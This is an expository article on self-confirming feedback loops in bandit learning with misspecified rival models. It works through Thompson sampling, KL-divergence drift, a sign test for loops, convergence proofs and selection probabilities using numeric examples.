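# Self-confirming feedback loops in agents that learn with rival models

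## An agent that acts on one of several rival models

In a self-confirming feedback loop, an agent's belief and the data it collects keep strengthening each other, whether or not the belief is true. This can happen wherever an agent learns only from the results of its own actions. For example, a seller may have two theories of demand. In the first, customers care little about price, so a high price earns the most. In the second, they walk away easily, so a low price earns more. The seller leans towards the first theory and charges the high price, so the sales figures show demand only at that price. If both theories are somewhat wrong, but the first is closer to actual sales at the high price and the second is closer at the low price, each week's figures tend to raise the seller's confidence in the first theory. The seller then has less reason to try the low price. Had the seller started with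 the low price, the same market could have produced growing confidence in the second theory. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) use such a firm as an illustration in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, and prove that if it picks prices by a common randomised rule, it eventually settles on one of the two prices for good, possibly the less profitable one.

### The bandit problem and its vocabulary

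Most work on such loops uses the *bandit problem*, in which an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of actions, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards, and sees only the reward of the action it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a website that chooses which banner ad to show and learns an ad's click rate by showing it.

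A *model* is a candidate account of the world that gives the distribution of rewards for every action, including actions the agent never takes. For example, a gambler choosing between two slot machines, Left and Right, has two models, A and B.

| | Chance that Left pays | Chance that Right pays | Better machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.4 | Left |
| Model B | 0.3 | 0.5 | Right |
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.7 | Right |

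These are *disagreeing models* because a different action is best under each. The set is also *misspecified* because neither model matches the true distributions under every action. If the gambler had a third model identical to the bottom row, the set would be correctly specified, however little probability she initially gave that model.

Her *posterior* is her current set of probabilities for the models, which she updates by Bayes' rule. After each pull, she multiplies each model's probability by the chance of the observed result under that model, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A win on Left has a chance of 0.6 under A and 0.3 under B, so a single win moves her from even odds to two thirds for A and one third for B. The *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's, are often easier to follow because each observation adds a term. They start at zero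 for even odds, and a win on Left adds ln 2, about 0.69, while a loss adds ln(0.4/0.7), about −0.56.

Under *Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933 and grew out of the design of clinical trials, the agent draws a model at random from the posterior and plays the action that is best under that model. With probability two thirds on model A, the gambler pulls Left in two rounds out of three on average. Under the *greedy rule*, the agent plays whatever looks best on current estimates and never tries another action just to learn about it. At the same belief, the gambler estimates that Left pays half the time and Right about 43% of the time, so under this rule she always pulls Left.

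That choice reduces her reward, although she cannot see this. *Regret* is the reward lost relative to always playing the truly best action. Right beats Left by 0.2 wins per pull, so a hundred pulls of Left lose her twenty wins on average. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) uses the usual standard for long-run success, sublinear regret, which means that the average loss per round must shrink towards zero. An agent stuck on the wrong machine has linear regret, because it loses the same amount on average in every round.

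### Learning from data the agent does not influence

How far a model is from the truth needs a measure, and Bayes' rule supplies one. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler) is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by using a model in place of the truth. If outcome y has true probability P(y) and the model gives it Q(y), then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln[P(y)/Q(y)],

with the sum running over all outcomes. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and positive otherwise. For a fair coin and a model on which heads has probability 0.6, it is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.020.

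Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied what an agent comes to believe when none of its candidate models is right. The agent only observes, and the data come independently from a fixed source. As observations accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidate with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, or on several candidates if they tie. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, illustrate this with a fair coin and an observer who allows only four values for the chance of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the truth are roughly 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the observer becomes almost certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, even though it is 0.5.

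The log-odds between any two candidates are a sum with one term per toss, and by the law of large numbers the average term approaches the difference between the candidates' KL divergences. The sum therefore grows in proportion to the number of tosses, and the probability of the worse-fitting candidate shrinks exponentially. From even odds between 0.6 and 0.3, a hundred tosses with exactly fifty heads leave 0.6 ahead by about 800 to one. Luck can reverse this for a while. Forty heads in the hundred, which is unusual but not extremely so, would leave 0.3 ahead by about 350 to one. But the observer's beliefs don't affect the coin, so later tosses still come up heads about half the time and eventually outweigh the bad start.

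Belief behaves differently when candidates fit exactly equally well. If the only candidates for the fair coin are 0.25 and 0.75, the terms average zero and the log-odds wander without direction, so belief swings forever between near-certainty in one value and near-certainty in the other. With a continuum of candidates, large families of them can fit equally well because they make identical predictions. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) refines Berk's theorem for that case. Updating favours explanations that need fewer exact coincidences and that survive small departures from those coincidences. In Jin's example, a worker with a stalled career can attribute it to a lack of ability, or to real ability that bad circumstances exactly cancel. The worker comes to believe the first explanation because it needs only one coincidence, while the second needs two.

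### When the agent's actions choose the data

In a bandit problem, each action produces its own data, and a model can fit the data from one action well and the data from another badly. Left behaves like the earlier fair coin, with A as the 0.6 model and B as the 0.3 model. Pulls of Left therefore favour A, whose divergence is 0.020, compared with 0.087 for B. Pulls of Right favour B, whose divergence is 0.082, compared with 0.184 for A. Which model fits best overall depends on how often the gambler pulls each machine.

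Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, make this precise by weighting each action's KL divergence by how often the agent plays it. If the gambler splits her pulls evenly, the weighted figures are about 0.102 for A and 0.085 for B, so B fits better. A fits better once more than about 60% of her pulls are on Left. Their tax example has the same structure, but with a continuous choice. A worker who mistakes a progressive income tax for a flat one infers a flat rate equal to the average rate on what she earns. If she works more, the average rate rises, and so does her estimate. She never learns that the rate on her last hour of work is higher than this average, so she works more than is good for her.

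Berk's argument fails here because it relies on the law of large numbers, which requires a fixed source of data. The gambler's mix of pulls depends on her belief, which depends on the rewards, which depend on the mix. An unlucky run also matters more than it did with the coin, where it had no effect on later tosses. It now changes which machine she pulls next, and so the source of the evidence that might have corrected her, which means that a few early rewards can permanently decide what she believes.

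### Two ways to stay wrong

A false belief can last because the agent never collects the data that would correct it. Russo and colleagues describe a greedy agent with three machines that pay out with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. It happens to start with the worst one and wins twice. Its estimate for each of the other two is still 0.5, so it keeps playing the worst machine, and its estimate for that machine drifts to the true value of 0.7. Its estimates for the two better machines stay wrong because it never tries them. A seller can get stuck in the same way when two possible demand curves cross. Both curves predict the same sales at the price where they cross, so no amount of sales data at that price will show which curve is right. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, call such a price uninformative.

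The other possibility is that the data do bear on the belief and favour a false model over its rivals. In Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 paper, an instructor praises good performances and criticises poor ones. Her comments have no effect, and each performance is independent of the last. But a poor performance is usually followed by a better one, and a good performance by a worse one, because extreme results are rare. Her model ignores this and assumes that only her comments can raise or lower performance. She correctly observes that, on average, students improve after criticism and do worse after praise, but she attributes this to her comments and ends up criticising even some above-average work. She has plenty of data on both praise and criticism, and more would only make her more certain.

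The difference matters most for correcting false beliefs. If the true model is among the candidates, its KL divergence is zero under every action, so a false model can at best tie with it, and only while the agent keeps to actions on which the two agree. The tie will break if the agent keeps occasionally trying actions on which they disagree. Esponda and Pouzo stress that under misspecification, beliefs can stay wrong, and keep depending on the agent's own behaviour, even if experimentation never stops. The gambler who has settled on Left has both problems, because she no longer finds out how well Right pays and each pull of Left favours A on average. Forcing her to pull Right one time in ten would not be enough to change her mind in the long run, since with nine pulls in ten on Left the data as a whole still favour A.

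The two failures entered the literature separately. In the 1970s economists began to describe equilibrium as a state in which learning has ended, so that new data no longer lead agents to revise their theories (Hahn, 1973, *On the notion of equilibrium in economics*). *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) showed that a seller who experiments optimally among a finite set of prices may still never learn the true demand. McLennan extended the result to a continuum of prices in 1984 and called the outcome incomplete learning. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) introduced a version for game theory, in which players hold correct beliefs about whatever their play reveals and possibly false ones about the rest. None of this work required agents to have a wrong set of models. Some economists had considered agents with erroneous theories as early as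 the 1970s, but according to the 2026 survey by Esponda and Pouzo they lacked a systematic link to Berk's theorem. Esponda and Pouzo made that link general in 2016 with Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which agents believe only the models that best fit the data their own actions produce. Much of the work that followed assumed an agent who always takes the action that looks best on current beliefs. Dai and colleagues replaced that agent with one that uses Thompson sampling, whose random draws give both actions a chance of being chosen for as long as the agent remains unsure.

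## How each action moves belief, and the sign test for a self-confirming loop

Whether a loop confirms itself depends on how far and in which direction a typical reward from each action moves the agent's belief. Dai and colleagues work this out for two actions and two models, the smallest case that can have a loop. Rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1, which both models correctly specify, but the models differ on the average reward. Under model ν (nu), the average reward is 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. Model γ (gamma) swaps these values. The true averages are 0.6 for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2, so model ν correctly ranks action 1 higher, but neither model has the correct average for either action.

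### Once round the loop

Let π be the agent's belief in ν, and let S = ln[π/(1 − π)] be its log-odds, so that π = 1/(1 + e^(−S)). In each round, the agent chooses an action by Thompson sampling. It draws ν with probability π and plays action 1, or otherwise draws γ and plays action 2. After receiving a reward R, it adds to S the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of R's likelihood under ν to its likelihood under γ. The new S determines the new π, which sets the probability of each action in the next round.

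For normal rewards with variance 1, a reward R from action i adds

(νi − γi)(2R − νi − γi)/2

to the log-odds, where νi and γi are the average rewards that the two models predict for that action. In the example this comes to 2R for action 1 and −2R for action 2. A high reward therefore counts in favour of whichever model recommended the action, and a negative reward counts against it.

Suppose the agent starts at even belief, so S = 0, then plays action 1 and receives 0.6. That reward is about 3.3 times as likely under ν as under γ, so it adds 1.2 to the log-odds and raises belief in ν from 0.5 to 0.77. The agent now has a 77% chance of playing action 1 again. If it plays action 2 in the second round and receives 0.2, the log-odds fall by 0.4 to 0.8, and belief in ν falls to 0.69. If it then plays action 1 in the third round and receives −0.5, the log-odds fall by another 1.0, and belief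 in ν drops to 0.45. The agent now slightly favours γ, although the environment has not changed.

### The evidence drift

The rewards in the first two rounds, 0.6 and 0.2, equalled the true averages, so each update equalled the average update for its action. The *evidence drift* of action i, written Δi, is the average change in log-odds each time the agent plays that action. Here Δ1 = 1.2 and Δ2 = −0.4. On average, each play of action 1 moves the log-odds towards ν three times as far as each play of action 2 moves them towards γ.

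The drift is a difference between two KL divergences. Let p be the true density of rewards under action i, and let f_ν and f_γ be the densities under the two models. Averaging over true rewards,

Δi = E[ln f_ν(R) − ln f_γ(R)].

Adding and subtracting ln p(R) inside the average turns this into

Δi = E[ln p(R)/f_γ(R)] − E[ln p(R)/f_ν(R)] = KL(p‖f_γ) − KL(p‖f_ν).

A positive drift means that ν is closer to the truth than γ under that action. It does not mean that ν is close.

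For two normal distributions with variance 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means. If g(i) is the true average reward of action i, then

Δi = [(g(i) − γi)² − (g(i) − νi)²]/2 = (νi − γi)(2g(i) − νi − γi)/2.

For action 1, ν's prediction is off by 0.4 and γ's by 1.6, so the divergences are 0.08 and 1.28 and the drift is 1.2. For action 2, ν's prediction is off by 1.2 and γ's by 0.8, so the divergences are 0.72 and 0.32 and the drift is −0.4. The sign of the drift therefore depends only on which prediction is closer to the true average. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017) reached the same rule in *Active learning with a misspecified prior* for an agent who has two models and receives payoffs continuously.

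The size of the drift also depends on how far apart the two predictions are. If they coincide, the drift is zero even when both are wrong. In an example from Fudenberg and colleagues, both of a seller's models predict a profit of zero at the middle price, while the true figure is −0.3. Profits at that price don't help her choose between the models because they are equally likely under both. If rewards have variance σ² instead of 1, the drift is divided by σ², but its sign stays the same.

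Statisticians used this average long before anyone applied it to bandits. According to Good's *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Alan Turing calculated it in 1940 or 1941 to judge in advance how well a codebreaking procedure would work. The philosopher Charles Peirce had already called the log-likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence" in 1878. Turing also found that if the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its variance is twice its mean. Good remarks that this variance was disconcertingly large in practice.

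The noise is larger relative to the drift in the example. If ν were true, each play of action 1 would add 2 to the log-odds on average, with a variance of 4, as in Turing's result. The true average of 0.6 reduces the mean to 1.2, but the variance is still 4 because it depends only on the gap between the two predictions. A single play of action 1 has about a 27% chance of moving belief away from ν, the model it favours on average. A play of action 2 has about a 42% chance of moving belief away from γ. The drift outweighs this noise over hundreds of plays of one action, but it may not over the first few.

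### The threshold belief

Under Thompson sampling the agent plays action 1 with probability π and action 2 with probability 1 − π, so the average change in log-odds at belief π is

πΔ1 + (1 − π)Δ2.

In the example this is 1.6π − 0.4. At even belief the log-odds rise by 0.4 per round on average, and at a belief of 0.77 they rise by about 0.83. At a belief of 0.1 they fall by 0.24. Setting the expression to zero gives the *threshold belief*,

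π = −Δ2/(Δ1 − Δ2) = 0.4/1.6 = 0.25.

One play of action 1 offsets three plays of action 2, so the evidence balances when the agent plays action 1 only a quarter of the time. Above this threshold of 0.25, the average evidence raises belief in ν further, and below it, the evidence favours γ.

The same calculation explains why, in the example of the gambler with two slot machines, model A fitted better once more than about 60% of her pulls were on Left. Under Thompson sampling, the share of pulls on Left equals her belief in A, so her threshold belief is also about 0.60. If she starts at even odds, she is below this threshold, and the average evidence moves her towards B, which in this case recommends the better machine.

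The agent can cross the threshold of 0.25 and return just as abruptly, because a typical step in the log-odds is larger than 1.1, the distance from even belief to the threshold. From even belief, the agent has roughly a one in four chance of being below the threshold after a single round. The threshold is not the probability that the agent ends up believing ν or γ, which also depends on where the agent starts and how noisy the steps are.

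The agent cannot predict the drift in its belief. Fudenberg and colleagues note that, by the agent's own probabilities, its belief should stay the same on average. When it gives the two models equal weight, it expects action 1 to yield zero on average, halfway between their predictions. The true average is 0.6, so the results tend to be higher than the agent expects, and it takes this as evidence for ν.

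### The sign test

Since the average drift is a mixture of Δ1 and Δ2, their signs, together with whether the models disagree, determine what kind of loop the agent is in. The table uses Dai and colleagues' numbers. The disagreeing models are always ν = (1, −1) and γ = (−1, 1), and only the truth changes. The agreeing models are ν = (1, −1) and γ = (0.6, −0.6), which both recommend action 1.

| Models | Signs of the drifts | Name | True averages | Δ1, Δ2 | Average effect on belief |
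|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on action 1 | Only Δ1 matters | Agreement | 0.95, −0.5 | 0.06, −0.12 | Towards ν if Δ1 is positive, towards γ if negative |
| Disagree | Δ1 > 0 > Δ2 | Self-confirming | 0.6, 0.2 | 1.2, −0.4 | Away from the threshold, on both sides |
| Disagree | Both positive | Uniform dominance by ν | 0.7, −0.7 | 1.4, 1.4 | Towards ν from any belief |
| Disagree | Both negative | Uniform dominance by γ | −0.7, 0.7 | −1.4, −1.4 | Towards γ from any belief |
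| Disagree | Δ1 < 0 < Δ2 | Self-defeating | −0.2, −0.6 | −0.4, 1.2 | Back towards the threshold, from both sides |

(The row for dominance by γ mirrors the one above it. In the agreement row, Dai and colleagues print −0.06 for Δ2, but their formula gives −0.12. The agent never plays action 2 there, so nothing depends on it.)

*Agreement* removes the loop. The agent plays action 1 whichever model it draws, so the data come from a fixed source and, by Berk's theorem, belief converges to the model that better fits action 1. This may be slow, since a drift of 0.06 takes about fifty rounds to move the log-odds from zero to 3, or 95% belief. If Δ1 is exactly zero, belief never settles, as with the tied coin models, and Dai and colleagues show that at any sufficiently late round it is almost certainly near 0 or near 1, with equal chances. This learning doesn't affect what the agent does, so if both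 models recommend the worse action, the agent plays it forever.

Under *uniform dominance*, belief still affects the choice of action, but the loop cannot change the result because the data favour the same model under either action. The average drift never falls below the smaller of the two actions' drifts. With true averages of 0.7 and −0.7, the log-odds climb by 1.4 per round whatever the agent plays. An agent that began by giving ν one chance in a million would reach even odds after about ten rounds on average. An earlier version of the paper by Dai and colleagues, which Dai wrote alone in 2025, proves a more general result for any finite number of models. If another model beats a candidate by some margin under every action, the candidate's expected probability shrinks exponentially under Thompson sampling.

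A dominant model can still recommend the wrong action. Suppose ν predicts average rewards of 0.5 and 0.4 for the two actions, γ predicts −1 and 2, and the true averages are 0.4 and 0.6. Model ν is much nearer to the truth on both actions, so belief converges to it and the agent settles on action 1, even though action 2 has the higher average reward. Dai and colleagues list an average regret of zero for uniform dominance with two actions, but they are assuming that the dominant model recommends the better one. KL divergence measures how well a model predicts each reward, and a model can predict both rewards fairly well yet rank them in the wrong order.

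In the self-confirming row, the sign test also fails to show which action is better. If the true averages in the main example were 0.2 and 0.6 instead of 0.6 and 0.2, action 2 would be better, but the signs would still be Δ1 > 0 > Δ2, meaning that each model gains from its own action.

Dai and colleagues point out that the signs also do not depend on how the agent chooses actions, because each drift compares the two models with the truth under one action. The choice rule affects only how much weight each drift gets. Replacing Thompson sampling with another rule would therefore change the figure of 0.25 but not the label "self-confirming".

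### Reading the signs from the rewards

The Gaussian formula has a simpler reading. It can be written as

Δi = (νi − γi) × [g(i) − midpoint of νi and γi],

so the drift is the gap between the two predictions multiplied by how far the true average lies above their midpoint. Now suppose that each model is the more optimistic one about the action it recommends, as in the example. If action 1 pays more than the midpoint of the two predictions for it, its data favour ν, the optimist about action 1. If action 2 pays more than its own midpoint, its data favour γ, the optimist about action 2. The loop is therefore self-confirming exactly when both actions pay more than the midpoint of the two predictions. If both pay less, it is self-defeating. If one pays more and the other less, one model dominates.

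Both midpoints in the example are zero, and the true averages of 0.6 and 0.2 are above them. Each action therefore does better on average than an agent with even belief would expect, and the agent's belief shifts toward the model that led it to choose that action. The same is true of the slot machines. Their rewards are wins and losses, not normal variables, so the balancing point is not exactly the midpoint, but it is very close to 0.45 for both machines, and both pay out more often than that.

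This reading needs a correction when one model is more optimistic than the other about both actions. Models that recommend different actions can differ in this way, but they cannot both be more pessimistic than their rival about their own recommendations, because at least one of them would then have to prefer the other's action. In Dai and colleagues' pricing example, a firm has two demand models with the same slope but different levels of demand. The high-demand model predicts more sales at every price and recommends the higher price. The loop is then self-confirming when sales are above the midpoint of the two models' predictions at the high price and below it at the low price.

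For example, suppose the high-demand model predicts sales of 12 minus the price, the low-demand model predicts 8 minus the price, and true sales average 7.5 minus half the price. The revenue-maximising prices are 6 under the high-demand model and 4 under the low-demand model. At a price of 6, the models predict sales of 6 and 2. The firm sells 4.5 on average, which is above the midpoint of 4 and so favours the high-demand model. At a price of 4, the models predict 8 and 4. The firm sells 5.5 on average, which is below the midpoint of 6 and so favours the low-demand model. With noise of variance 1, the drifts are 2 at the high price and −2 at the low price. This happens because both models overstate how strongly customers react to price. Dai and colleagues show that this kind of error can produce only self-confirmation or dominance, while understating customers' reactions makes the self-defeating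 pattern possible.

They also suggest that a firm can diagnose its situation by checking whether its models disagree on the best price and then working out which model the evidence favours at each price. This is sound, but the second step requires the true averages, which the firm has to estimate. In the main example, the agent would need about a hundred plays of action 2 to distinguish its true average of 0.2 from the midpoint of zero by two standard errors. Those plays would also move the log-odds by about 40 towards γ, so an agent that updated its beliefs along the way would be almost certain of γ long before the test gave a clear answer. The diagnosis works better on data from a fixed schedule of prices, collected before the firm starts acting on its beliefs.

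### Why strict self-confirmation needs misspecification

A self-confirming loop in the strict sense, with Δ1 > 0 > Δ2, cannot occur if either model is true. Suppose ν is the true model. Its KL divergence is then zero under both actions, which leaves

Δi = KL(p‖f_γ)

for each action. A KL divergence is never negative, so neither Δ1 nor Δ2 can be negative, and the condition Δ2 < 0 fails. If γ is the true model, the same argument shows that neither drift can be positive, and the condition Δ1 > 0 fails.

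The argument depends on KL divergence never being negative. Turing put this in terms of evidence, saying that the weight of evidence in favour of a true hypothesis is, on average, at least zero. Good notes that the physicist J. Willard Gibbs had the inequality by 1902. It follows from another fact that Turing noticed. If p is the true density and f a rival, the likelihood ratio f(R)/p(R) averages exactly 1 under p, because multiplying it by p(R) and summing over all rewards adds up the rival's probabilities, which total 1. The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, so the average of ln[f(R)/p(R)] is at most 1 − 1 = 0. The KL divergence is the negative of that average, so it is at least zero.

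Individual rewards can still count against a true model, and a long run of them can make the agent doubt it. But no action produces data that favour a false model over a true one on average. In the example, if the true averages were 1 and −1, as ν predicts, both drifts would be 2. An agent that favoured γ and kept playing action 2 would see rewards of about −1 where γ predicts 1, and would soon favour ν instead. A false model can at best tie with a true one, as at an uninformative price, and a tie leaves a false belief in place without strengthening it. The argument compares models in pairs, so it also holds when the true model is one of many candidates.

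Misspecification is necessary for a strict loop but not sufficient, since the dominance example is misspecified too and has no strict loop. The errors must also be large compared with the disagreement between the models. For γ to gain from action 2, the true average must be nearer to γ's prediction than to ν's, so ν's error on action 2 must be more than half the gap between the two predictions. Similarly, γ's error on action 1 must be more than half the gap between the predictions for that action. In the example both gaps are 2, and the errors are 1.2 and 1.6. If the two models differed by only 0.02 on each action, errors of just over 0.01 could be enough. The drifts would have the same signs but would be tiny, so the loop would take far longer to become noticeable.

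## Why belief settles on one model, and the odds of each ending

In a self-confirming loop, the average evidence pushes belief away from the threshold on both sides, but that alone does not prove that belief must settle at one end. Tudor (2025), in *A Transience Criterion For Uniformly Bounded Markov Chains*, gives a classical counterexample, a process that jumps from any whole number i above zero to either 3i or 0 with equal chances. It moves up by i/2 on average, yet it keeps returning to 0. A drift can also fade too fast to prevent returns. In another of Tudor's examples, a process moves up or down by one each round, with a small upward drift that shrinks as it climbs. The process eventually escapes upwards for good if the drift at position i is 1/(i + 1), but keeps returning if the drift is half that.

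The log-odds under Thompson sampling have neither problem. In the main example, where ν = (1, −1), γ = (−1, 1) and the true averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the reward from either action changes the log-odds by a normally distributed amount with variance 4, however extreme the belief. The drift, or average change, also doesn't fade at the extremes. It approaches Δ1 = 1.2 as belief in ν nears 1, and Δ2 = −0.4 as that belief nears 0. Dai and colleagues use these facts to prove that belief converges to one of the two models with probability 1, and that each model has a positive probability of being the one it converges to.

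### Why the log-odds leave for good

The proof uses a bounded measure of how far belief is from the threshold. Let D be the distance between the current log-odds and the log-odds at the threshold, which are ln(0.25/0.75), or about −1.1. Then let

U = e^(−αD),

where α is a small positive constant. U is 1 at the threshold and approaches 0 as belief approaches either extreme. If U tends to fall everywhere outside some middle range of beliefs, the agent can visit that range only a limited number of times.

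Because the steps are normal, their effect on U is easy to bound. On the side of ν, one play of action i multiplies e^(−αD) by an average of at most

e^(−αΔi + α²v²/2),

where v² is the variance of the step. With α = 0.1, this factor is about 0.90 for action 1 and 1.06 for action 2. The mixture of the two is below 1 once the agent plays action 1 more than 39% of the time. The same calculation on the side of γ shows that U also falls on average when belief in ν is below about 12%. The middle range therefore runs from 12% to 39%, with the threshold of 25% inside it.

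Suppose belief in ν has reached 99.9%. U is then about 0.45, while it is at least 0.91 throughout the middle range. U is never negative and cannot rise on average until belief re-enters that range, so it has at most about a 50% chance of getting back up to 0.91. Belief therefore has at least about a 50% chance of never returning to the middle range. From 0.1% belief in ν, the same reasoning gives at least a 38% chance of never returning.

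An agent in the middle range has some chance of reaching one of these extremes, because a normal reward can be arbitrarily large in either direction. Each visit to the range therefore has at least some fixed chance of being the last, so the visits eventually stop. The same argument applies to any wider range, so the log-odds eventually leave every bounded interval for good. They cannot keep jumping from one extreme to the other, because the jump needed gets longer as they move outwards, and normal rewards make very long jumps vanishingly rare. So they go either to plus infinity, where belief in ν tends to 1, or to minus infinity, where it tends to 0.

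Dai and colleagues frame the argument in terms of 1 − U, which they say rises by at least some fixed amount per round outside the middle range. This cannot be right, because 1 − U never exceeds 1 and has less room to rise as belief becomes extreme. The conclusion still holds without the fixed amount. Tudor quotes a criterion from Mertens and colleagues, for processes with a countable set of states, that requires only a bounded function that does not increase on average outside a finite set and is lower somewhere outside that set than inside it. U plays the same role here, although the log-odds vary continuously.

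### In what sense the ending is final

Dai and colleagues call the two endings absorbing. An absorbing state of a random process is usually one that the process can enter but never leave, but belief never enters either of these. Every reward has a positive likelihood under both models, so it changes the log-odds by a finite amount, and no finite number of rewards can bring belief to exactly 0 or 1. An agent that has nearly settled on ν therefore still has a small chance of drawing γ and playing action 2 in the next round.

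The ending is final because this chance shrinks quickly. As belief in ν approaches 1, the agent almost always plays action 1, and by the law of large numbers the log-odds in favor of ν grow by about 1.2 per round. The odds against ν therefore fall to about 30% of their previous value in a typical round. If belief in γ approaches 1 instead, the log-odds in its favor grow by only 0.4 per round, so the odds against it fall to about 67% of their previous value. In both cases doubt shrinks exponentially, so the chances of playing the rival action, summed over all future rounds, are finite, and the agent plays it only finitely often.

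Because doubt shrinks exponentially, the agent eventually plays the rival action for the last time and then plays one action forever. If doubt shrank only in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, the chances of playing the rival action would add up to infinity. The agent would then keep returning to it, though more and more rarely, even though its belief still converged. No one watching can identify the last play when it happens, because another is always possible.

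### The selection probability

Which model wins depends on chance. The *selection probability* u(s) is the probability that belief ends at ν when the log-odds start at s. It satisfies an averaging equation. If Z is the random change in the log-odds in the next round, then

u(s) = E[u(s + Z)],

with u tending to 0 as s goes to minus infinity and to 1 as s goes to plus infinity. The equation holds because the chance of ending at ν now must equal the average of what that chance will be one round later. The two limits are needed because any constant also satisfies the averaging equation.

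No other bounded function meets all three conditions. If a bounded function w meets them, its average value stays the same from round to round as the log-odds move. In the long run, w is close to 1 when ν wins and close to 0 otherwise, so its average approaches the probability that ν wins. Since the average never changes, w must equal that probability from the start, which is u.

The main text of the paper by Dai and colleagues gives the probability that ν wins as u at the starting log-odds. The paper's appendix on regret instead gives this probability as −Δ2/(Δ1 − Δ2), which is wrong because that expression is the threshold belief. If Δ1 rises, each play of action 1 favours ν more strongly, so the threshold falls and ν needs less initial support to gain ground. This should make ν more likely to win, but the appendix's formula makes it less likely.

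### A closed form for small steps

Dai and colleagues define u only as the solution of the averaging equation. The formula derived next, which is not in their paper, holds approximately when the two actions produce steps with the same variance v² and each step is small.

For small steps, u(s + Z) is close to u(s) + Zu′(s) + Z²u″(s)/2. Averaging over Z and cancelling u(s) from both sides of the averaging equation leaves

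μ(s)u′(s) + v²u″(s)/2 = 0,

where μ(s) = πΔ1 + (1 − π)Δ2 is the average drift at belief π. This is the equation for a *diffusion*, a random path that moves continuously instead of in jumps. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *Diffusion Approximations for Thompson Sampling in the Small Gap Regime*, derived a limit of this kind for Thompson sampling with Gaussian beliefs about rewards instead of two rival models. The lecture notes *One-dimensional homogeneous diffusions* give the general solution, in which u′ is proportional to the exponential of −∫2μ(s)/v² ds. The chance of ending at the upper end is the share of the total area under this curve that lies below the starting point.

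Now define

a = −2Δ2/v² and b = 2Δ1/v².

Both are positive in a self-confirming loop. They measure how strong each action's drift is relative to its noise. With these definitions, u′(s) is proportional to π^a(1 − π)^b. A small change ds in the log-odds changes belief by π(1 − π)ds, so writing the area in terms of belief lowers both exponents by one. For an agent with prior π in ν, the result is

u = ∫₀^π x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1) dx / ∫₀¹ x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1) dx.

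This is the regularised incomplete beta function with parameters a and b, evaluated at the prior π. It is also the probability that a beta-distributed variable with those parameters falls below π, so standard statistical software can compute it.

The main example has a typical step of about 2, so the formula is at most a rough guide. Dividing all its averages by ten gives a version with small steps. The models become ν = (0.1, −0.1) and γ = (−0.1, 0.1), and the true averages become 0.06 and 0.02, while the variance of the rewards stays at 1. The drifts are then 0.012 and −0.004, and v² is 0.04. This gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.6. The threshold belief is still 0.25.

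| Prior belief in ν | Chance that ν wins | Chance that γ wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

An agent with an even prior ends at ν with probability 0.77, whereas the appendix's formula gives 0.25. An agent that starts at the threshold, where the average evidence is balanced, still ends at ν about two times in three. Chance can move its belief either way, but the drift that reinforces a move towards ν is three times as strong as the drift that reinforces a move towards γ, so a move towards ν is more likely to last. The two models have equal chances at a prior of about 0.07, well below the threshold. At a prior of 0.1, the average evidence favours γ, but the agent is still slightly more likely to end at ν.

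High confidence in γ is also much less secure than high confidence in ν. An agent with 99% belief in ν has about a 2% chance of eventually settling on γ, while an agent with 99% belief in γ has about a 34% chance of eventually settling on ν. The agent would put the chance of a reversal at 1% in both cases, because it expects no drift in its belief.

When the two actions differ in noise, the integral has an extra factor but can still be computed numerically. In the first example, the gambler with two slot machines, pulls of Left move the log-odds much more erratically than pulls of Right. From even odds, the approximation gives her roughly a one in five chance of ending with model A and pulling Left forever. Even at 90% belief in A, she has about a 40% chance of ending with B, whereas at 90% belief in B she is very unlikely to end with A.

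### Path dependence

Two agents with the same models and the same even prior can face the same environment and end up almost certain of different models. If a hundred agents start the scaled-down example at even belief, about 77 will settle on action 1 and 23 on action 2. All of them will become almost certain they are right, so an agent's final confidence can't be used to tell whether it chose the better action. Both endings are Berk–Nash equilibria, and Dai and colleagues point out that Thompson sampling adds a way of selecting between them.

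Early rewards have so much influence because they change which evidence the agent collects next. Bayes' rule gives them no extra weight. In the scaled-down example, a reward of 1 from action 1 adds 0.2 to the log-odds whether it comes in the first round or the thousandth. The same set of actions and rewards would produce the same belief in any order. But by the thousandth round the agent may be playing the same action almost every time, and the same reward would then hardly affect its behaviour.

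The closed form shows how quickly this influence declines. When belief in ν is 0.25, a shift of 0.2 in the log-odds changes the chance that ν wins by about 2 percentage points. When belief is 0.99, the same shift changes it by about 0.2 points. The slope π^a(1 − π)^b is largest at the threshold belief, π = a/(a + b), so a little more evidence changes the chance that ν wins most there.

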